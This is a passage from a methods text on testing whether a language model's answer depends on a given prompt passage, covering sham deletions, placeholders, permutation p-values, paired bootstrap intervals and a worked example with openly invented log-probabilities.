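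When a prompt's order matters, a tester can often still reorder part of it. If a user's third message comes with ten retrieved documents, the tester can shuffle those documents within the message and leave the conversation in order. Adding dates to a chronology makes its order less important, but the tester then has to generate a new response from the dated prompt. If no passage can be moved, a placeholder is the better control. The earliest message in a conversation is an exception, because deleting it doesn't change the distances between the later messages.

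## Deciding whether a drop exceeds the disruption

Replacing a passage with a placeholder or reordering the passages controls for only some of the side effects of deletion. A sham deletion, which removes an irrelevant passage, measures them together, because any drop it causes should come from disruption. The name comes from surgical trials in which some patients receive an incision but no treatment, to measure the effect of the operation itself. If a sham deletion lowers the response's log-probability by 0.1 nats, a drop of 0.12 nats from deleting the tested passage means very little, while a drop of 2.9 nats is hard to explain as disruption.

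### Choosing the shams

A good sham resembles the tested passage in everything except what it contributes to the answer. Length is the easiest property to match, by counting tokens with the tested model's tokenizer.

The sham should be close to the tested passage in the list, since the position curves described earlier are often steepest at the ends. If the tester knows where the evidence is, the sham should also be on the same side of the evidence as the tested passage, so that both deletions shift the evidence in the same way.

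The sham must not contain the answer, and searching for the answer and its common variants catches the obvious cases. *What Would Fix This RAG Failure?* (Du, 2026) applied a stricter filter to questions that a small model had answered wrongly. It accepted a passage as irrelevant only if the title and text matched none of the annotated evidence, the passage did not contain the answer, and a second model judged that it did not imply the answer or the evidence. Deleting such passages still corrected 162 of 1,190 wrong answers, or 13.6%. Some of these corrections may be chance, because a test that starts from wrong answers can only find improvements. But in a separate sample, with length and position matched, a gain of 10.1 points remained, so the passages' text probably caused most of the effect. A passage that looks irrelevant can therefore be a competitor, so it is worth using several shams.

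When the tested passage is the evidence itself, a sham deletion cannot fully match the real one. Each sham deletion changes the evidence's distance from the start or from the question, while the real deletion removes the evidence. The sham drops therefore show roughly how much disruption a comparable deletion can cause, and subtracting them gives an approximate content effect.

### The HybridQA deletion study

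*Does the Selected Object Reach the Reader?* (Vohra, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) mainly studies whether a search system loses a passage that an earlier step had selected. It uses HybridQA, a set of questions about tables whose cells link to Wikipedia passages, and keeps only questions for which exactly one linked passage contained the answer and the table did not. In the existing records, the model's answers matched the reference 28.6 to 31.0 percentage points more often when its five passages included that passage. Those prompts also differed in their other passages, their order and their length, so the researchers ran a deletion test with shams to isolate the linked passage.

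One experiment used 64 questions that the model had answered correctly with the linked passage and incorrectly without it in two earlier comparisons. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview ran three times on each of three prompts: the intact prompt, the prompt without the linked passage, and the prompt without a sham passage. The sham was the passage closest in length to the linked one that did not contain the reference answer. Only 59 of the questions had a suitable sham.

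| Prompt | Questions | Correct in at least 2 of 3 runs | Same valid answer in all 3 runs | Failed calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 64 | 63 | 51 | 13 of 192 |
| Linked passage deleted | 64 | 9 | 43 | 8 of 192 |
| Sham deleted | 59 | 57 | 54 | 3 of 177 |

Deleting the linked passage lowered the exact-match rate by 77.6 points (95% interval 68.8 to 85.4). On the 59 questions that had a sham deletion, the rate was 96.0% after the sham and 14.7% after deleting the linked passage, a gap of 81.4 points (71.8 to 89.8).

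Accuracy was 4.0 points higher with the sham deleted than with the intact prompt, although the interval ran from 9.0 points higher to 1.1 points lower. Failed calls may explain this gain. Vohra and colleagues scored a failed call as a wrong answer, and 6.8% of the intact calls failed compared with 1.7% of the sham calls. When they left the failures out, the order of the two conditions on F1 changed. The main result doesn't depend on how they treated the failures, because both gaps caused by deleting the linked passage were still at least 73.4 points under the least favourable assumption.

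The researchers matched the shams to the linked passages for length but not for position in the list. If the linked passages were mostly at the top and the shams in the middle, the two deletions shifted the remaining passages differently. That could hide an effect of a few points, but the position effects measured in short lists are far too small to explain a gap of 77 points.

A more serious limitation is that the researchers selected questions for which the passage had already made the difference between a right and a wrong answer. As they acknowledge, 77.6 points is therefore not an estimate for ordinary questions. The selection may also have made the shams look more harmless than usual, because the model had already answered these questions correctly in two kinds of prompt.

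### Shams on ordinary questions

*REALHOP* (Tao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison that didn't select questions by how much the evidence mattered. It used 790 questions from one benchmark and 300 from each of four others, all multi-hop, meaning that they require combining several facts. One condition deleted one piece of the annotated evidence, and the control deleted background text with about the same number of tokens. The table gives average accuracy, in percent, for DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen 3.7 Max.

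| Benchmark | Intact | Evidence deleted | Control deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 87.4 | 65.4 | 87.3 |
| HotpotQA | 81.2 | 69.7 | 81.5 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 88.6 | 74.5 | 89.1 |
| FalseCoTQA | 63.8 | 36.3 | 59.9 |
| Plausible Distractors | 87.8 | 44.8 | 86.4 |

On the first three benchmarks, the control deletion changed accuracy by half a point or less. The other two contain passages designed to lead the model to a wrong answer, and the control deletion lowered accuracy on them by 3.9 and 1.4 points. DeepSeek V4 Flash lost 7.2 points on FalseCoTQA. Deleting an ordinary distractor may give the misleading passages more influence, though the researchers did not test this. Like the HybridQA study, theirs matched the amount of deleted text but not its position.

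Average accuracy can stay stable while individual answers change. On MuSiQue, 2.2 to 3.4% of the correct answers became wrong after the control deletion, and other answers must have improved to keep the average level. A single changed answer is therefore weak evidence that the deleted passage mattered.

Larger deletions change more answers. *Evaluating Context Compaction on the Questions That Come Later*, a 2026 study of shortening prompts to a fixed budget, used random deletion as a baseline. Even when the evidence was intact, random deletion turned right answers wrong in 11% of cases for one model and 5% for gpt-6-luna. When it damaged the evidence, the rates were 35% and 28%. A test that removes half the prompt should therefore use sham deletions that also remove half the prompt.

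These studies measured accuracy, and the drop in the answer's log-probability after a deletion can be a much less reliable signal. In *SELD*, Lei and Liu (2026) tested four models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters by deleting one annotated evidence sentence from a context and, separately, another sentence of exactly the same length from the same paragraph. Among pairs in which neither deletion changed the answer, the drop was larger for the evidence sentence in only 53.9% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance.

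Lei and Liu propose a different score. They compare the model's log-probabilities for the first token of the answer, across the whole vocabulary, under the intact and shortened prompts. The score is one minus the correlation between the two sets. It ranked the evidence sentence above its sham in 82.7% of the same cases. The signal remained when they ignored the 1,000 most likely tokens, so it came largely from tokens the model would almost never choose.

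This is good evidence that something in the model responds to the sentence's absence. It is weaker evidence that the original answer depended on that sentence, because the annotation marks text that supports the answer, and the model may have used other text or its memory. If so, the small drop was correct. Either way, a tester who sees an unchanged answer and a small positive drop learns very little about which sentence the model used.

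### How many shams

Suppose a tester deletes m shams, and b of them cause a drop at least as large as the tested passage's. The p-value is

(b + 1) / (m + 1).

If the tested passage is no different from the m shams, its drop is equally likely to have any rank among the m + 1 drops. Its chance of being the largest is therefore 1/(m + 1), which is the smallest p-value the test can give. With seven shams that minimum is 0.125, and reaching 0.05 takes at least 19 shams.

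Using b/m instead gives a p-value of zero whenever the tested passage has a larger drop than all its shams. Phipson and Smyth (2010) explain in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* why this is wrong and why the error matters most when there are many tests. If a tester scored 1,000 irrelevant sentences against 19 shams each, about 50 would have a larger drop than all their shams by chance. Those 50 would all have a p-value of zero, so no correction for multiple tests could remove them.

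The formula assumes that the tested passage and the shams are exchangeable, meaning that only their content distinguishes them in advance. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) gives the formal conditions for random permutations. Exchangeability fails if the passage is in the last slot and the shams come from the middle, or if the passage has 400 tokens and the shams have 100.

The tester also has to choose the passage before looking at the drops. In a prompt of eight passages, the one with the largest drop will have a p-value of 1/8 against the other seven even if none of them matters. Testing all eight and correcting with the Bonferroni method, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, requires a p-value of 0.00625 or lower and therefore at least 159 shams. *Refit the Probe* (2026) takes the same approach when removing directions from a model's internal activations.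 It compares each removal with 500 random ones, which allows a p-value as low as about 0.002, and corrects for its eight main tests.

Few prompts contain 19 suitable shams, but the tester can combine results from several prompts. If the chosen passage has the largest of eight drops in each of two unrelated prompts, the probability of that by chance is 1/64, or about 0.016. With many questions, one sham per question is enough. The tester counts how often the tested passage's drop exceeds its sham's, as Lei and Liu did. By chance this should happen half the time, so 59 or more times out of 100 would be significant at 0.05 in a one-sided test.

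Another way to get more shams is to put off-topic passages of the same length in the tested passage's own slot. Deleting any of them leaves the same shortened prompt, so the score of that prompt cancels when the tester compares the drops:

[f(C) − f(C without passage)] − [f(C with off-topic passage) − f(C without passage)] = f(C) − f(C with off-topic passage).

The right-hand side is the replacement drop, so an off-topic placeholder is equivalent to a sham deletion with a perfectly matched slot, and 19 different placeholders allow a p-value as low as 0.05. By the KL argument, however, this comparison is biased toward the tested passage, because the placeholders were absent when the model wrote the response. Scoring a reference answer instead of the model's response avoids this bias. Ordinary sham deletions don't have it, because the sham passages were also in the prompt.

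### Size, spread and noise

A p-value doesn't measure the size of an effect. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) presents a method that reports p-values and effect sizes separately. It samples many answers before and after a change to the prompt and compares them by meaning, so it also works for models that don't return log-probabilities. In a deletion test, the natural measure of effect size is the excess drop, which is the tested passage's drop minus the typical sham's. Any change to the prompt produces a positive drop on average, and the subtraction removes much of it.

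The typical sham drop should be measured by the median rather than the mean, because some shams may turn out to be relevant. If seven sham drops are 0.03, 0.05, 0.06, 0.08, 0.10, 0.12 and 2.40, the median is 0.08 and the mean is 0.41. The 2.40 drop raises the mean about fivefold but hardly changes the median. A relevant sham can still raise the p-value, because its drop may be larger than the tested passage's.

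A paired bootstrap gives the margin of error for results over many questions. The tester calculates the excess drop for each question, randomly samples the same number of questions with replacement, and averages their excess drops. After 10,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the averages form the confidence interval. Tao and colleagues kept all of a question's results together when resampling, so its score with the intact prompt always stayed paired with its score after deletion.

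Pairing matters because some questions, such as those with long responses, have large drops whatever the tester deletes. Suppose the tested drops and the sham drops each have a standard deviation of 1 nat across 100 questions, with a correlation of 0.8. The standard error of the average difference is 0.063 nats if the tester pairs them and 0.141 if the tester treats them as unrelated. Liao, Deng and Ren (2026) use such an interval in *Evidence Interfaces Shape How Retrieval-Augmented Readers Use Support*. A model trained and tested on the supporting text alone scored 0.016 higher on F1 for HotpotQA than one that used the full context, but the interval from 300 questions ran from −0.020 to 0.053, so they did not count it as a gain. Resampling also accounts for the large variation between questions found in *Lost in the Evidence?*.

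The same prompt can also receive different scores on different runs. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) explains that servers process requests in batches, that the other requests in a batch affect the result, and that successive requests may go to different chips. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that this variation was negligible for tokens with probabilities near 0 or 1 and significant between 0.2 and 0.8. Noise therefore matters most for responses the model was unsure of and for long responses, which contain more tokens.

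Scoring the intact prompt five times shows how large the noise is. If the scores vary by 0.03 nats, a difference of 0.02 between two passages is within the noise. An error in the intact score matters less than an error in a score after deletion, because the tester uses the same intact score to compute every passage's drop. The error shifts every drop equally, so it changes neither the ranking of the passages nor the excess drop.

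Researchers who sample new answers need repeated runs because the answers can vary even when the prompt doesn't change. In the HybridQA study, the model gave the same valid answer in all three runs for only 51 of 64 intact prompts. Because the three runs repeat the same question, Vohra and colleagues averaged them for each question before calculating their intervals.

### A full run on eight passages

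A prompt contains a short instruction, eight labelled passages of 150 tokens each, and the question "When did the bridge open?" The response is "1931". Passage 3 gives the opening date, and passage 7 says that the old ferry service began in 1926. The other passages are irrelevant to the question. The tester chooses passage 3 to test before scoring anything.

The tests take 33 passes through the model: one for the intact prompt, eight deletions, 16 replacements with two kinds of placeholder, and eight that each move one passage to the front. Each pass processes at most about 1,300 tokens and generates none. Every passage keeps its original label. The intact prompt gives the response a log-probability of −0.40, or a probability of 0.67. The other invented log-probabilities are as follows.

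| Passage | Deleted | Neutral prose in its place | Off-topic passage in its place | Moved to the front |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Town history | −0.45 | −0.43 | −0.46 | −0.41 |
| 2. Engineer | −0.52 | −0.48 | −0.51 | −0.42 |
| 3. Opening date | −3.30 | −3.00 | −3.35 | −0.55 |
| 4. Tolls | −0.47 | −0.45 | −0.49 | −0.41 |
| 5. Repainting | −0.50 | −0.46 | −1.24 | −0.42 |
| 6. River fish | −0.43 | −0.42 | −0.45 | −0.40 |
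| 7. Old ferry | −0.12 | −0.09 | −0.14 | −0.25 |
| 8. Harbour lock | −1.30 | −0.44 | −0.47 | −1.28 |

Passage 1 is already at the front, so moving it there leaves the prompt unchanged. The two scores still differ by 0.01 nats, which gives a first estimate of the noise between runs.

Subtracting these scores in the ways described earlier gives four drops for each passage.

| Passage | Deletion drop | Replacement drop, neutral prose | Replacement drop, off-topic | Front drop |
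|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Town history | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| 2. Engineer | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 3. Opening date | 2.90 | 2.60 | 2.95 | 2.75 |
| 4. Tolls | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| 5. Repainting | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.84 | 0.08 |
| 6. River fish | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 7. Old ferry | −0.28 | −0.31 | −0.26 | −0.13 |
| 8. Harbour lock | 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.02 |

The other seven deletions serve as shams for passage 3 and need no extra computation. Their median drop is 0.07 nats, so passage 3 has an excess drop of 2.83 nats. No sham has a drop as large, which gives a p-value of 1/8. No result from this one prompt could have reached 0.05, so the main evidence is the size of the drop and its persistence under every control. Repeating the test on a second question would lower the smallest possible p-value to 1/64.

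Passage 8 shows why shams should match the slot of the passage being tested. The passage is about the harbour lock and has no bearing on the answer, yet deleting it causes a drop of 0.90 nats, which makes the response about 2.5 times less likely. That is far above the median drop for the other seven passages, which is also 0.07. Their mean is 0.43 because passage 3 is now one of the shams. However, none of those shams was in the last slot. Deleting passage 8 puts the ferry passage, with its rival date, next to the question. With any placeholder in slot 8, the drop almost disappears. The front drop almost disappears too, because moving passage 8 to the front had already put the ferry passage last.

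The high off-topic score for passage 5 comes from the placeholder, which describes a railway station that opened in 1934. Using a different off-topic passage as the placeholder should reduce the replacement drop to about the level of the neutral prose.

Passage 7 has a negative score in every column, so removing its rival date helps the response wherever the passage is. The passage does less harm at the front of the prompt than near the question.

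### Reading the patterns

The table covers these patterns and several others. "Drop" means a drop clearly larger than the shams'.

| Deletion | Two placeholders | Deletion from the front | Likely explanation | Next check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop | Drop with both | Drop | The response depends on the passage's content | Read the text after the gap for broken references |
| Drop | Neither | None | Deletion moved another passage into a better or worse position | Average over several orders |
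| Drop | Neither | Drop | The shorter prompt, or a missing label or wrong count | Check the labels, then compare shams of the same length |
| Drop | One only | Either | One placeholder is distorting the score | Read that placeholder and try others |
| Drop | Drop with both | None | The model uses the passage only near its original slot, or its order carries meaning | Try other slots, and read the passage for "instead" or "from now on" |
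| None | Drop with both | None | The placeholders do harm, for example by prompting a refusal | Generate an answer with each placeholder |
| Negative | Negative with both | Negative | The passage competes with the response | Look for a rival answer |
| None | Neither | None | The model ignored the passage, knew the fact already or had a second copy | Delete possible duplicates together |

The first row is compatible with a broken reference because neither placeholders nor reordering repairs a pronoun that has lost its referent.

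In the last row, a second copy can hide a very large effect. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) tested how agents with long-term memory use evidence spread across their records. Deleting all the support for a record shifted the log-odds by a median of 28 to 37, while deleting one of several redundant paths to the same conclusion shifted them by 0.1 to 1.4. A drop no larger than the shams' therefore means that the response did not need the passage with the rest of the prompt present, but the model may still have used it.

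### When plain deletion is enough

Plain deletion is enough for a developer deciding whether to cut a passage, as long as the developer also checks fresh answers to enough questions to distinguish a drop from noise.

Plain deletion is also enough for screening, because the drops only rank sentences for reading and no conclusion depends on any single score. Someone with 200 sentences can delete each one in turn, read the ten with the largest drops, and run the controls only on those that look surprising.

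Deletion with a few shams is usually enough to decide whether a response relied on a passage when the drop is many times larger than every sham's and the passage plainly states the answer. The opening-date passage met both conditions, and the placeholders added little to what its deletion drop already showed. The results of Tao and colleagues also suggest that deleting one irrelevant piece of background from an ordinary question-answering prompt rarely changes a current model's answer. A study that finds a 20-point loss in average accuracy over hundreds of such questions doesn't need placeholders to show that the evidence mattered.

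The full set of controls is worth running in the remaining cases: when the drop is less than about 1 nat, when the passage is first, last or next to either, when the prompt contains a plausible wrong answer, when the response is long, and when the result will have consequences for someone. A small drop that supports a surprising conclusion should be backed by at least two placeholders and a front drop.

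### What a published result should report

Many disagreements between deletion results come from choices that papers leave out. Lei and Liu set a good example by fixing their inputs, code and two main tests before running any model, and by marking every later analysis as such, although they did not register the plan with an outside body. Vohra and colleagues report every failed call and how much their conclusions could change because of them. A reader judging a deletion result needs to know:

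- the model, its version, and whether the researchers ran it themselves or through a company's server
- the size and number of the passages, and how the researchers chose the ones to test
- whether they deleted, masked or replaced the text, and with what
- what happened to the labels and any stated number of documents
- whether the response was sampled, greedy or a reference answer, and how long it was
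- whether the score is a total, an average per token, or a change in the answer, and whether it includes citations
- how many shams there were, how closely they matched the tested passage in length and slot, and how the researchers checked that they were irrelevant
- the tested drop, the median sham drop and the range of the shams, including negative values
- the number of questions, a paired interval, and the smallest p-value the design allowed
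- how many passages and hypotheses the researchers tested, and which tests they fixed in advance
- how much the score varied when they repeated the intact prompt, and how they treated failed calls
- the drops for all the passages in at least one example prompt, with the text, so that a reader can check the gaps.
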